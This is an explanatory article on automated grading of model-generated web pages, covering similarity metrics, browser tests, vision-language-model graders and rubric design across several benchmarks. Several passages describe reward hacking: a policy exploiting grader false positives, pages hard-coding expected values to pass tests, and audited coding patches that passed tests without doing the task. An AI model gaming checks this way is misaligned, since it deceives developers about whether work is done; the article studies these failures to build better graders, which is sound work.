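# Model-based graders as automated verifiers for generated web pages

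## What it takes to grade a generated web page

A language model can generate a web page from a request or from a picture of a page to imitate. It writes HTML for the content, CSS for the styling and JavaScript for the behaviour, and a browser turns these into a page that visitors can see and use. Developers used to check whether the page was right by eye, or with programs that measure how closely two pages resemble each other. A newer option is a model-based grader, a second language model that examines the page and returns a score or a verdict. The grader is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, and it often compares the page with a reference, such as a screenshot, a video or a set of example pages.

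A model might be given a screenshot of an online service's pricing page and asked to reproduce it. The screenshot shows three price cards in a row, with the middle one highlighted, and a switch above them for monthly or yearly billing. The model's page matches the layout, colours and highlight, but clicking the switch does nothing, so the monthly prices stay on the screen. Anyone comparing only the two pictures would call the copy nearly perfect, even though a customer couldn't use it to see the yearly prices.

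### Why a page is hard to grade

Graders mostly compare rendered pages because comparing the generated code with the original code works badly. *Design2Code* (2024), a benchmark for turning screenshots into code, explains that developers can implement the same page in many ways and that a minor difference in code can change the rendered page a great deal. For example, three price cards can look the same whether they are built with a CSS grid, a flexbox row or a table, but one wrong digit in a width can push the third card onto a new line. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that text comparison penalises differences that users cannot see.

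Browsers also render the same text differently. *vWitness* (2020), a system that uses computer vision to certify what a browser displays, documents pixel-level differences in letter height, width, spacing, brightness and colour. A strict pixel match could therefore fail a faithful copy of the pricing page just because it was rendered in a different browser.

And often no single page is the correct one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-V Bench*, grade pages against a written instruction with no reference layout at all, because one instruction allows many valid designs. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RefCraft*, set 300 tasks in which the request comes with screenshots of one to five existing pages and may ask for the layout of one and the colours of another. Resemblance to any one screenshot is then the wrong measure, so they split each request into rubric items, requirements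 that a grader can check separately. (RefCraft's own word for them is keypoints.)

People also need to use the page, and its appearance is a poor guide to whether it works. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) gave models 201 tasks that asked for interactive demonstrations of scientific ideas. Kimi-K2.5 produced a polished interface with a slider, a scatter plot and toggles, none of which responded. GPT-5.4 produced a sparse page whose controls all worked. Across five scientific fields, at least 93% of Qwen-3.5's applications built successfully, but its interaction rate, a measure of how often user actions change anything, stayed between 12% and 19%. The exact meaning of these percentages is a little unclear, because the formula for the rate counts pages with at least one responsive control, while one of the charts sets it beside counts of individual controls. Newer models still make this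 kind of error. In RefCraft, a music sequencer by Grok 4.6 follows its visual references but loses the user's edits on saving.

Finally, some requirements are matters of taste. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) showed 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens and asked which screen in each pair was better. On average, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 72% on forms but fell to between 54% and 57% on login screens and media players. Designers also disagreed about pricing screens, where some wanted a calm layout with a short list of plans and others wanted a denser one that showed more at once.

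How an evaluator frames the question also matters. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts comparing pairs of pages agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a written rubric, agreement was 92% on a set of 50 pairs. Excluding ties, agreement was 91.3% without the rubric and 95.5% with it, so much of the original disagreement seems to have been about when to call two pages equal.

### From code to score

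Published graders differ in their details but follow much the same sequence. They load the code in a browser, collect evidence, judge it, and combine the judgments into a score. RefCraft is a good example to walk through because Wang and colleagues document its settings closely.

Grading starts with loading the page through Playwright, a library that controls a real browser from a script. A page that fails to load should count as a failure, because leaving it out of the average would make a model that often writes broken code look better than it is. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), which grades interfaces over several rounds of requests, avoids this by keeping blocked rounds in the evaluation.

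To collect evidence, the RefCraft evaluator reads the rubric items and plans up to eight page states to expose, such as "yearly billing" on the pricing page. It tries up to four candidate controls for an item and allows 900 milliseconds for the page to change. It also measures the page at three narrower widths, down to a phone's 390 pixels, and tests it with awkward content such as an unbroken string of 80 characters.

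Ordinary code then passes or fails the items that a measurement can decide. A VLM rates the rest, about 87% of the scored items, from 0 to 3. Before choosing a rating, it has to write down the required value, the observed value and the difference between them. *HTMLCure* (2026) instead divides the work between two models. One reports facts from the screenshots without scoring, and the other assigns scores from the evidence without seeing the images.

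The rule for combining judgments can affect the score more than any single judgment. RefCraft computes three quantities on a scale of 0 to 100: B, the mean over all rubric items; C, the completion rate of the worst-performing core goal; and R, how well the page uses its references as the request asked. The final score is the minimum, S = min(B, C, R). Suppose the pricing page has 20 rubric items and passes every one except the switch. A plain average of the items, which is B, would give the page 95. But if the switch is a core goal, C is 0, so S is also 0.

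Wang and colleagues also tried a single overall rating per page, which gave scores 42.3 points higher than the full procedure. They caution that this comparison changes both the fineness of the ratings and the rule for adding them up, so it cannot by itself show which procedure is more accurate.

### What each kind of evidence can show

If the source code contains no instruction for handling a click, that is enough to show that the switch is dead. Finding such an instruction is weaker evidence that the switch works, because the function may look for the price elements under a name that the page never uses. The code then looks correct, but clicking does nothing. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists form validation and page routing among the features whose correctness depends on run-time behaviour, which reading code cannot reliably establish. RefCraft withholds the source code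 from its VLM because code can contain unsupported claims, for instance that the page follows the reference colours.

Withholding a page's code from the grader is defensible, but it reduces accuracy when the grader has little other evidence. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the code and a screenshot of each of two pages, it matched the human preference in 70.3% of cases. It did so in 69.6% of cases with code alone and 60.6% with screenshots alone. The screenshots showed only the opening view, so the model could judge the pages' behaviour only from the code, which probably explains part of the drop without it.

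A screenshot is good evidence for the three cards, the palette and the highlight, but it can't show whether the switch works, because a working switch and a broken one look the same. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of relying on images alone by removing the browser measurements and action records. Out of 918 checks of core functions, the number that the evaluator could not resolve rose from 26 to 437.

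The reference has the same limitation. The pricing screenshot shows only monthly prices. A grader can check that the prices change after a click, but it can't check the yearly prices against the original unless the request states them or the reference includes a second view. RefCraft's references therefore include frames captured during scripted scrolling, hovering and clicking.

Page measurements are numbers that a script reads from the browser, such as colours, fonts, positions and how many pixels the content overflows the window by. They can show whether the highlight is exactly the right blue or the third card runs off the edge of a phone screen, but not whether the highlight makes the middle card attractive. Measurements can cover behaviour too. The probe in I-WebGenBench operates the controls and checks for any change in the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of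 page elements. It would detect the dead switch, which would change nothing. But if the knob slid across and the prices stayed the same, the probe would still count the page as having responded, because the DOM would have changed.

For that case a grader needs a record of the actions and of how the page looked before and after them. In *LongWebBench* (2026), a model receives both screenshots and judges whether the intended change took place, which would expose the sliding knob. HTMLCure's instructions treat identical frames after an interaction as proof of a broken control. That rule gives the correct result for the pricing page but is a bit too strong in general, because identical frames can also mean that the click missed the switch or that the change happened outside the captured view. A recording also doesn't cover actions that nobody tried. *WebCompass* (2026) combines browser operation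 with scripted tests because scripts miss visual quality and clicking through a page is an inefficient way to verify complicated internal states.

### Who judges, and what the score is for

A hand-written check is a grader made of ordinary code, either a formula for visual similarity or a browser test with a fixed pass condition, such as "click Yearly, then confirm that the price text has changed". A model-based grader works from a request or a rubric and can handle requirements that nobody knows how to write as code. A human can do both, but slowly. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, compares the three as sources of training signal. Tests are cheap to run and relatively hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also cheap and cover more, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert review covers what the user intended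 and is hard to game, but it is too expensive to use at the scale of training.

Benchmarks use scores to compare models, and a grader for this purpose can still be useful if it makes some errors. If it misses switches that don't work to the same degree in every model's pages, the scores will be too high, but the ranking may still be correct.

The other use is to train a model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes several pages for a request, and the grader gives each page a number, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes high-reward pages more likely, commonly by comparing each page's reward with those of the other pages for the same request. The policy gets no other information about what the developers wanted. If the grader sees only screenshots, a page with a working switch gets the same reward as one whose switch does nothing, so training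 doesn't favor the working one. Worse, the grader wrongly accepts some pages because of features that the policy can learn to produce. These errors are exploitable false positives, and a policy that uses them to raise its reward without doing the task any better is reward hacking.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the pricing page, and the only requirement under test is that the switch changes the prices. A person tries the switch in each attempt and labels whether it works. The grader then judges the same ten attempts.

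| Pages | Human label | Grader's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | works | accept | true positive |
| 5 | works | reject | false negative |
| 6, 7, 8 | does not work | accept | false positive |
| 9, 10 | does not work | reject | true negative |

A false positive occurs when the grader accepts a page that fails the requirement, and a false negative occurs when it rejects a page that meets it. The false positive rate is the share of failing pages that the grader accepts, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The false negative rate is the share of good pages that it rejects, 1 of 5, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted pages that meet the requirement, 4 of 7, or 57%. Recall is the share of good pages that the grader accepts, 4 of 5, or 80%. The agreement rate is the share of all cases where the grader and the human agree, 6 of 10, or 60%.

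Page 5 might have a working switch labeled "Annual" instead of the rubric's "Yearly". Li and colleagues report a similar case, in which a page had a rating row called "Presentation" instead of the required "Demonstration". Human evaluators accepted it as equivalent, but a language model and an interactive agent both rejected it.

Precision and agreement depend on the mix of pages as well as on the grader. If only 10 of 100 pages have a working switch, as might happen early in training, a grader with the error rates above accepts 8 good pages and 54 bad ones, so its precision is 13%. If 90 of 100 pages work, the same grader accepts 72 good pages and 6 bad ones, and its precision is 92%. Agreement can also make a grader look better than it is. A grader that accepts everything agrees with the human on half of the ten pages in the table, and would agree on nine of ten if nine switches worked.

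Two graders can also have the same agreement rate but make opposite errors. Li and colleagues built 502 small cases, each with a page's code, a task and a label for whether the page supports the task. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%, because it tended to accept code that looked relevant but did not work. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates the page, had a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a task and marked the page as faulty. Both agreed with the labels in 75.1% of cases. In a discussion of test suites for software repair, the Qwen Team noted that false positives in training reinforce wrong behaviour, while false negatives penalise right behaviour. The same reasoning applies to web pages.

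In all these counts, the human label is taken as correct. That is safe enough for the switch, but not for judging which of two pricing pages looks better, because designers disagree. In DesignPref, a grader that matched one designer's choices perfectly would still agree with another designer only 62% of the time on average.

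## Graders written by hand: similarity formulas and browser tests

Hand-written similarity formulas and browser tests are older than model-based graders and still common. The kinds of mistakes these hand-written checks make are the main reason to try a model-based grader.

### Measuring how alike two pages look

Early work on page generation compared the generated code with the original code, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. In 2024, *Design2Code* compared the rendered pages instead. Its test set has 484 real web pages, and a program scores a screenshot of each generated copy against the original.

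The program starts by locating the blocks of text on both pages, such as headings, labels and prices. Text-recognition tools made too many errors, so it recolours each piece of text in the HTML and finds the pieces by their colours in two extra screenshots. It then pairs blocks from the two pages so that the wording within the pairs is as similar as possible overall, and drops any pair with a similarity below 0.5. Four scores between 0 and 1 follow from the result:

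- Block-Match = (area of the matched blocks in both pages) / (area of all blocks in both pages). Missing text and invented text both lower it.
- Text = 2 × (characters that the two blocks share) / (total characters in the two blocks), averaged over the matched pairs.
- Position = 1 − max(|x′ − x|, |y′ − y|), averaged over the matched pairs. Here (x, y) is the centre of a block in the reference and (x′, y′) its centre in the generated page, on a scale from 0 to 1 in each direction.
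- Colour applies CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look to the human eye, to the text colours of each pair, and averages the similarities.

A fifth score compares the two screenshots as whole images. The program paints over the text, resizes both screenshots to squares and passes them to CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and the score is the similarity between the two embeddings.

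Suppose the text blocks on the original pricing page cover 50,000 pixels, of which the switch's labels, "Monthly" and "Yearly", take up 1,000. If a copy omits the switch but matches the rest, the two pages have 99,000 pixels of text between them, of which 98,000 match. The copy's Block-Match is therefore 98,000 / 99,000, or about 0.99. Because the formula weights each block by its area, the missing switch lowers the score by only about 0.01, even though customers can no longer see the yearly prices.

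For Position, suppose another copy has a taller header, which pushes every block down by 60 pixels in a screenshot 1,000 pixels high. Each block's centre is off by 0 horizontally and 0.06 vertically, so each pair scores 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The taller header lowers this page's score six times as much as the missing switch lowered the other page's.

A wrong price also barely lowers the score. If a copy shows $18 where the original has $10, the two blocks share two of their three characters, so their Text score is 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67. If 19 other pairs match exactly, the average is still 0.98.

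### How well the scores predict what people choose

*Design2Code* compared its scores with human judgment on a sample of 100 pages. Five people saw each original beside two copies, one of them always by Gemini Pro Vision, and a majority vote decided which copy was closer. The paper then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies the difference between the copies on each score by a weight and turns the sum into a probability that people prefer the first copy.

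On pages not used to fit it, the regression picked the preferred copy 79.9% of the time. Comparing that with the 50% expected from chance overstates how well it did, because some of the comparisons were lopsided and so easier to predict. GPT-4o's pages, for example, won or tied against the Gemini baseline at least 96% of the time.

| Score | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 |
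| Block-Match | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 0.49 |
| Colour | 0.35 |
| Text | −0.35 |

The negative weight on Text is odd, since the instructions told people to check the content first. The researchers think people notice layout, colour and whether the content is there, but don't read it closely. They see this as a weakness of the human judges and advise readers not to treat those judges as the final authority.

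But the formula may be part of the explanation. Text averages only over matched blocks, so a page that drops half its paragraphs can still score close to 1, and Block-Match already accounts for the missing text. Text therefore measures small differences in wording between blocks that mostly agree, and someone comparing two screenshots could easily overlook those differences.

The scores match human judgments much more closely for whole models than for individual pairs of pages. The researchers removed Text, refitted the regression and predicted how often each of ten systems would beat the baseline. The predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the human results. So the scores can rank models in roughly the right order while getting one pair of pages in five wrong, which is a bigger problem for training than for a benchmark.

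Li, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Sketch2Code*, report a similarly strong relation for a formula that considers only layout. Their models work from hand-drawn sketches, which show neither the exact text nor the colours, so scoring those would make little sense. The formula sorts the elements of a page into types, such as text blocks, images, navigation bars and buttons. For each type c, it compares the area A that those elements cover in the reference with the area A′ that they cover in the generated page:

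IoU(c) = (area that A and A′ have in common) / (area that A and A′ cover between them)

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Layout similarity is the average IoU over all types, weighted by each type's share of the total area on the two pages.

Human raters also marked whether each generated layout was satisfactory. Across ten models, layout similarity and the share of satisfactory pages had an r² of 0.87, so a straight line accounts for 87% of the variation between models. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.72.

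Ten models is a small sample, and layout similarity doesn't rank even these ten exactly as the raters did. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a higher layout similarity than GPT-4o mini (14.2 against 11.5 out of 100), but raters were satisfied with 8% of its pages and 12% of GPT-4o mini's. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with a layout similarity of only 21.6, and raters were satisfied with 36% of its pages.

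### Why a dead switch can get full marks

A copy of the pricing page that reproduces the screenshot exactly gets 1.00 on all five of Design2Code's scores even if its switch does nothing, because none of the scores depends on what happens after a click. A copy with a working switch and the slightly taller header gets 0.94 for Position and probably a little less than 1 for CLIP, so any average of the scores ranks the broken page above the working one.

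*Design2Code* was designed to measure appearance. The researchers removed the scripts from the reference pages and told the models that they needn't write any JavaScript, so a switch that depends on a script doesn't work even in the reference pages. They leave interactive pages to future work. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that a page works.

The taller header affects layout similarity even more. If the switch counts as a button and is 40 pixels high, a shift of 60 pixels leaves no overlap between its old and new positions, so the IoU for buttons is 0. For a text block 400 pixels high, the two positions overlap by 340 of the 460 pixels they span, which gives an IoU of 0.74. Customers would hardly notice the difference. The formula also recognises element types by their HTML tags, so a switch built from generic containers might not count as a button.

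The CLIP score has the opposite weakness and barely drops for some serious faults. In one Design2Code example, a model revised a page that lacked much of its content, which raised Block-Match from 0.48 to 1.00 but CLIP similarity only from 0.87 to 0.91. Across all the systems in the study, average Block-Match ranged from 12 to 93 out of 100 and average CLIP similarity from 78 to 90, so even a very poor page gets a CLIP score that looks respectable.

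A copy can also improve on the original. When the researchers asked people which page was better designed, without telling them which was which, people chose GPT-4V's version over the real page 64% of the time. A similarity formula can only lower the score for such improvements. That is reasonable when the request is for an exact copy, but it makes the formula a poor grader when the user would be happy with something better.

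To catch the dead switch, a grader has to find it and click it, which is the job of a browser test.

### A browser test for the switch

Suppose the request for the pricing page gives monthly prices of $10, $20 and $40 and sets each yearly price at ten times the monthly one. It also asks the page to calculate the yearly prices from a price list that the owner can edit. A test of the switch could run as follows:

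1. Open the page in a browser window 1,280 pixels wide and wait for it to load.
2. Find the element with the id "billing-switch". If there is none, fail the page.
3. Read the three price elements and confirm that they show $10, $20 and $40.
4. Click the switch.
5. Wait up to one second for the prices to change.
6. Read the price elements again and confirm that they show $100, $200 and $400.
7. Click the switch once more and confirm that the monthly prices return.
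8. Pass the page if every confirmation succeeded.

A page fails at step 6 if its switch does nothing or if the knob slides across without changing the prices, because the page still shows the monthly prices.

The test can also fail a page that works. It finds the switch by its id, a name in the HTML that visitors never see, so if the model named the element "plan-toggle", the test stops at step 2. The test could search for the visible label "Yearly" instead, but then a page that says "Annual" fails. A page with a separate button for each billing period would suit customers but fail a test that expects a single switch. Later steps can also fail if the page writes "$100.00" where the test expects "$100", or takes a second and a half to fade in the new prices.

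Checkers for mathematical answers have a similar problem with equivalent forms. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, describes an audit that gave four checker configurations the same correct answers in rewritten form. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. Web pages vary much more than numbers, so a browser test has to allow for even more equivalent forms.

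The opposite error is to accept a page that only reproduces the expected values. The model could pass all eight steps with a script that shows $100, $200 and $400 at the first click and $10, $20 and $40 at the next, without reading the price list. If the owner then raised the cheapest plan to $12 a month, the yearly price would stay at $100 when it should be $120. This shortcut would be harmless if the prices never changed, but the request asked for a calculation, and hard-coded answers can pass a test that uses only one set of prices. Repeating the test with a different price list would catch this page, but not one with a fault that neither list exposes.

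### How often browser tests and people disagree

*FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often browser tests agree with people. The benchmark has 148 tasks, including web pages, tools and small games, each with its own script of tests. A page passes only if it passes every test. Reviewers with at least a year of software development experience also opened the pages and passed those that looked sound and did everything the request asked. Across pages generated by four models, the scripts and the reviewers agreed 90.54% of the time.

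A fresh set of tests would probably agree with the experts less often. A language model wrote the first versions of the scripts, which mishandled details such as colour values and element sizes. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where the scripts and the experts disagreed, corrected the unclear requests and faulty tests behind them, and repeated this until agreement was high. The requests also specify ids and class names for the important elements, which removes much of the naming problem, but someone who asks for a pricing page in ordinary language or supplies only a screenshot won't specify them.

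The published pass rates and agreement rates are enough to work out how many errors went in each direction. For example, the scripts passed 104 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pages and the experts passed 118, a difference of 14. They disagreed on 18 pages in all. The scripts must therefore have wrongly rejected 16 pages and wrongly accepted 2, taking the experts' verdicts as correct. The same calculation gives these figures for all four models:

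| Model (148 pages each) | Passed by scripts | Passed by experts | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 118 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 111 | 100 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | 101 | 7 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 123 | 124 | 6 | 5 |

In total, the scripts wrongly rejected 31 pages and wrongly accepted 25. The experts passed 443 of the 592 pages, so the false negative rate is 7% (31 of 443) and the false positive rate is 17% (25 of the other 149). There were more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances only because the experts passed most of the pages.

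For DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports a higher pass rate from the experts than from the scripts in its text, but a lower one in its table. If the text is right, the totals become roughly 42 wrong rejections and 14 wrong acceptances, with rates of 9% and 11%.

The discrepancy also affects the ranking. By the table's figures, DeepSeek-R1 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro in the scripts' scores but below it in the experts', so the errors differ enough between the two models to reverse their order. By the text's figures, the order is the same in both sets of scores.

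One of the published scripts shows how easily both errors can arise. It tests a page that lists financial products and has a menu to filter them by category. It counts the elements with the class "product-card" and checks that there are eight when the page opens, two after the script selects "fund" and eight again after it selects "all".

Many developers build such a filter by hiding the unwanted cards with a style rule. A page built that way would fail, because hidden cards remain in the DOM and the script counts them. But the script would pass a page that responded to "fund" by showing two insurance products. It would also pass a page with a blank product name, because it checks only that the name element exists.

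### Defective tests in general code

Audits of tests for general code give a sense of how flawed the tests can be, even in benchmarks that many laboratories rely on. All the figures in this part concern repairs and additions to existing software rather than web pages, so they aren't estimates for browser tests.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix reported problems in real open-source projects by running tests on each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because such tests make a task look hard for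 every model, and a sample of hard tasks will therefore contain a disproportionate number of these flawed tasks.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI classed about 30% of the tasks as broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. The 30% therefore covers more than wrong rejections, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59.4%.

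Repairing tests by hand takes a lot of work. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Even after that, Rajan used a language model to look for wrong patches that passed the tests in 100 of the remaining tasks, and found them in 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table with the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. Both resemble the pricing page that ignores its price list.

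An attack shows which wrong patches can pass a test, but models submit such patches far less often when nobody asks for them. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and found 12 that language-model reviewers confirmed as wrong, though that count is a lower bound.

Tests written by a language model can fail on correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, write more tests for 11 tasks whose tests seemed too weak. Each new test was supposed to fail on a particular wrong patch, and Rajan first ran it on the patch known to be correct. The correct patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

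A closer look at six faulty tests found ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of what the documentation described. The sample is small, and a newer model may well do better. But running the tests on a known correct solution is worth copying wherever such a solution exists. A screenshot of a pricing page doesn't provide one, because it has no working switch to test.

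Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a checker tends to accept wrong programs or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who wrote it. Tests that try too few cases accept wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Tests written by language models mostly err by rejecting correct programs. A single browser script can easily make both errors, since it can reject a correct page over a class name and accept a wrong one because it never checks the text inside the element.

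### What ordinary code does best

Ordinary code works best as a grader when the requirement is already something it can measure. One task in FrontendBench asks for a page that converts text into Base64, an encoding that represents any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. A model's page converted English correctly. The test script then entered Chinese text and checked that the output contained "5L2g5aW9", but the page produced nothing because the model had used a browser function that can't encode Chinese characters. A screenshot taken after a successful English conversion would have shown no fault. Someone testing the page by hand would have had to think of entering Chinese and know the correct output.

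Besides the pricing page's exact colours and its fit on a phone screen, a few lines of code can check that the tops of its three cards line up to the pixel and that each yearly price is ten times the monthly one. A vision-language model might miss a two-pixel misalignment or misread a digit, so there is little reason to use one for these checks when the browser can provide the exact values.

The other advantage is that the same page gets the same verdict each time, provided that the browser version, fonts, window size and waiting times stay fixed. A developer can then rerun a test after a change and attribute any difference in the result to the page. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In the audit of mathematical checkers, two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, and each would have repeated its wrong verdicts if rerun. But an error that recurs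 in the same place is comparatively easy to find, and correcting the test fixes it for every page graded afterwards.

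## Asking a model whether a page matches its reference

There is no known formula for checking whether a page is "green like this page, but calmer". A vision-language model can still attempt a verdict, because it can process the request, the reference and the new page together. A page can match its reference in several senses, so the usefulness of the verdict depends on what the model is asked to judge.

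### Copying a page and borrowing from one

Design2Code's references are targets, so a copy closer to the screenshot is better in every respect. RefCraft, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, has looser requests, which may borrow only parts of a reference or ask for the opposite of it. The researchers describe a page's look along six dimensions: layout, palette, typography, components, interaction and overall visual character. Each task gives every dimension one of five requirement types. For a pricing page with two reference pages, A and B, the types might work out like this:

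| Type | Part of the request | What the grader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "Arrange the cards like page A" | The same arrangement as in A's screenshot |
| Adapt | "Green like page B, but calmer" | The general direction, with no exact colour values |
| Invert | "None of page B's hard shadows" | A clear departure from B's shadows |
| Specify | "Body text of at least 18 pixels" | The stated value, whatever A and B look like |
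| Ignore | (nothing about button shapes) | Nothing at all |

A similarity score works only for "copy" and gives the wrong answer for "invert". Suppose one page reproduces B's hard shadows and gets a similarity of 0.95 on that feature, while another leaves them out and gets 0.30. A formula that rewards resemblance ranks the first page higher, even though it disregarded the request. Subtracting the similarity from 1 doesn't fix this, because the page without shadows would get 0.70 while a page with thick red outlines around everything, which nobody requested, might get 0.90. The grader would also still have to reward resemblance to A's layout. It has to treat resemblance as good, bad or irrelevant depending on the feature, and a single number for the whole page can't represent these distinctions.

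Across the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the average score was 98.9 out of 100 on "invert" items, 87.7 on "specify", 82.4 on "copy" and 75.5 on "adapt". The high "invert" score is weak evidence that the models used the reference, because a model that never looked at page B would probably avoid most of its peculiarities anyway. The same problem affects "copy" items to a lesser degree, since a model can match a conventional page by default. Wang and colleagues therefore included 100 deliberately odd designs, with clashing fonts or hard-edged shadows, among the 744 pages from which they drew references. They also reran two models without any screenshots. GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 52.1 to 17.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 37.1 to 11.1, so the overall score does depend heavily on the references.

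### One score from two screenshots

The simplest model-based grader calls a VLM once. It renders the generated page, takes a screenshot, and sends the screenshot and the reference to the VLM, which returns one number.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two vision-language models, includes a prompt of this kind. It tells OpenAI's o4-mini, by now an old model, which picture is the reference. It then asks for a similarity from 0 (completely different) to 100 (identical), with a short explanation. The researchers count a page as a faithful reproduction if it gets 80 or more. A pass mark of 100 would fail almost everything, they explain, because fonts and resolution differ slightly between renderings, and people mostly judge layout, colours and elements anyway. *UI2Code^N* (2025), which trains a model to write and polish interface code, has the same grader and the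 same pass mark:

accuracy = (number of pages with a score of at least 80) / (number of pages)

A pass mark makes the result easy to read but discards information. Copies scoring 81 and 99 count the same, while one scoring 79 counts as a failure, even though the same grader might easily give it 81 on a second run.

The GLM researchers chose o4-mini over CLIP because its judgments seemed closer to human preferences, especially on complex layouts. This is an observation from experience, which is weaker evidence than a measured agreement rate. They also checked pages by hand and found that those scoring 80 or more were generally consistent with the reference in both appearance and function. The model's comparison covers only the opening view, so it can't assess function.

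The wording of the prompt determines what the score measures. The similarity prompt in *LongWebBench* tells the model to ignore hover effects, animation and anything else that a static screenshot can't show. It also accepts different text as long as the layout is preserved. Under those instructions, a copy of the pricing page with a dead switch and three wrong prices should get full marks. That is acceptable in *LongWebBench* because a separate grader checks the page's functions. *Video2Code* (2026), which recreates pages from screen recordings, has the model judge appearance and function separately in one answer. For each interaction, the model gives a visual score from 0 to 100 and a pass or fail for the function, and it must justify the functional verdict.

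### Turning the request into rubric items

A rubric replaces the single number with many small verdicts, one for each requirement.

*PrismaCoder* (2026) applies rubrics to code with visual output. Some rubric items recur in every task, such as whether text is legible and whether elements overlap, while others are specific to one request, such as whether three product items form a vertical stack. In one example, a judgment of the whole image found that the output closely matched the reference in fonts, colours and general structure, but the rubric exposed wrongly shaped corners and hidden content. Writing the rubric and grading one output cost about 1.6 cents for a Python plot and about 5 cents in more demanding cases.

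Writing good rubric items is the difficult part. In RefCraft, ordinary code first converts the reference requirements and stated values into items. Claude Opus 5 leaves those unchanged and adds others for content, structure, navigation and function, quoting the words of the request that support each one, as required. Under its instructions, at most a fifth of the items may check only whether something exists. The rest must check whether it is right or whether its details are exact, because a billing switch that doesn't work would still pass "is there a billing switch?" An item about a hidden state must also name the action that reveals it. A grader that has only the opening view can't answer "Are the yearly prices correct?", but "after clicking Yearly, do the cards show $100, $200 and $400?" specifies the click the capture program needs to perform.

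GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the whole list twice, once for missing requirements and once item by item. In the second pass, it can reword or remove any item. It checks in particular for items with reversed scoring, such as one that rewards a page for copying what the user wanted to avoid. Ten web developers make the final revisions, leaving about 40 scored items per task.

*WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recreating web pages from video, goes furthest in splitting up requirements. Each item covers one visible property and has a yes-or-no answer. "Is the middle card blue, with rounded corners and a white button?" would become separate questions about the card's colour, its corners, the button and the button's colour. A card with square corners then fails only the question about corners, and the grader doesn't have to decide how much credit to give for partial success.

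A plain average of the split items gives more weight to an element with many describable properties than to one with few, because the first generates more items. In a rubric of 200 items, a decorative banner might account for 15 and the billing switch for 2, which makes the banner worth 7.5% of the score and the switch 1%. Block-Match has much the same fault because it weights text by area.

Rubrics also need rules for failures the page didn't cause. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) gives its human annotators 16 pass-or-fail items and exempts a page from failures that come from the test environment, such as a missing payment service or a form with no server to receive it. Without such a rule, a pricing page would fail for a "Buy now" button that can't work in a sandbox.

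### A rubric for a video

A video can show movement that screenshots miss, such as a menu sliding open or cards fading in during scrolling. WebVR has 175 reference videos, and how Dai and colleagues produce them affects what the scores mean.

Dai and colleagues start from screen recordings of real websites. One model describes each recording, and another rewrites the description for an invented business while keeping the layout and motion, so that no tested model can have memorised the page. Models then write a rubric from the new description, and five models each build the page from it. A program runs and records the five pages, and a model grades each recording against the rubric. The page that satisfies the most items becomes the reference. Dai and colleagues keep the 50 best references from each of the five models and discard any that satisfies less than half its rubric.

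Even the best page fails some items, so a pruning step deletes every item that the reference failed. Suppose the description of a pricing page calls for prices that fade when the billing period changes, but in the chosen reference they switch abruptly. A model given only the reference video can't infer the fade, so marking it down for omitting the fade would be unfair. After pruning, the rubrics have between 32 and 248 items.

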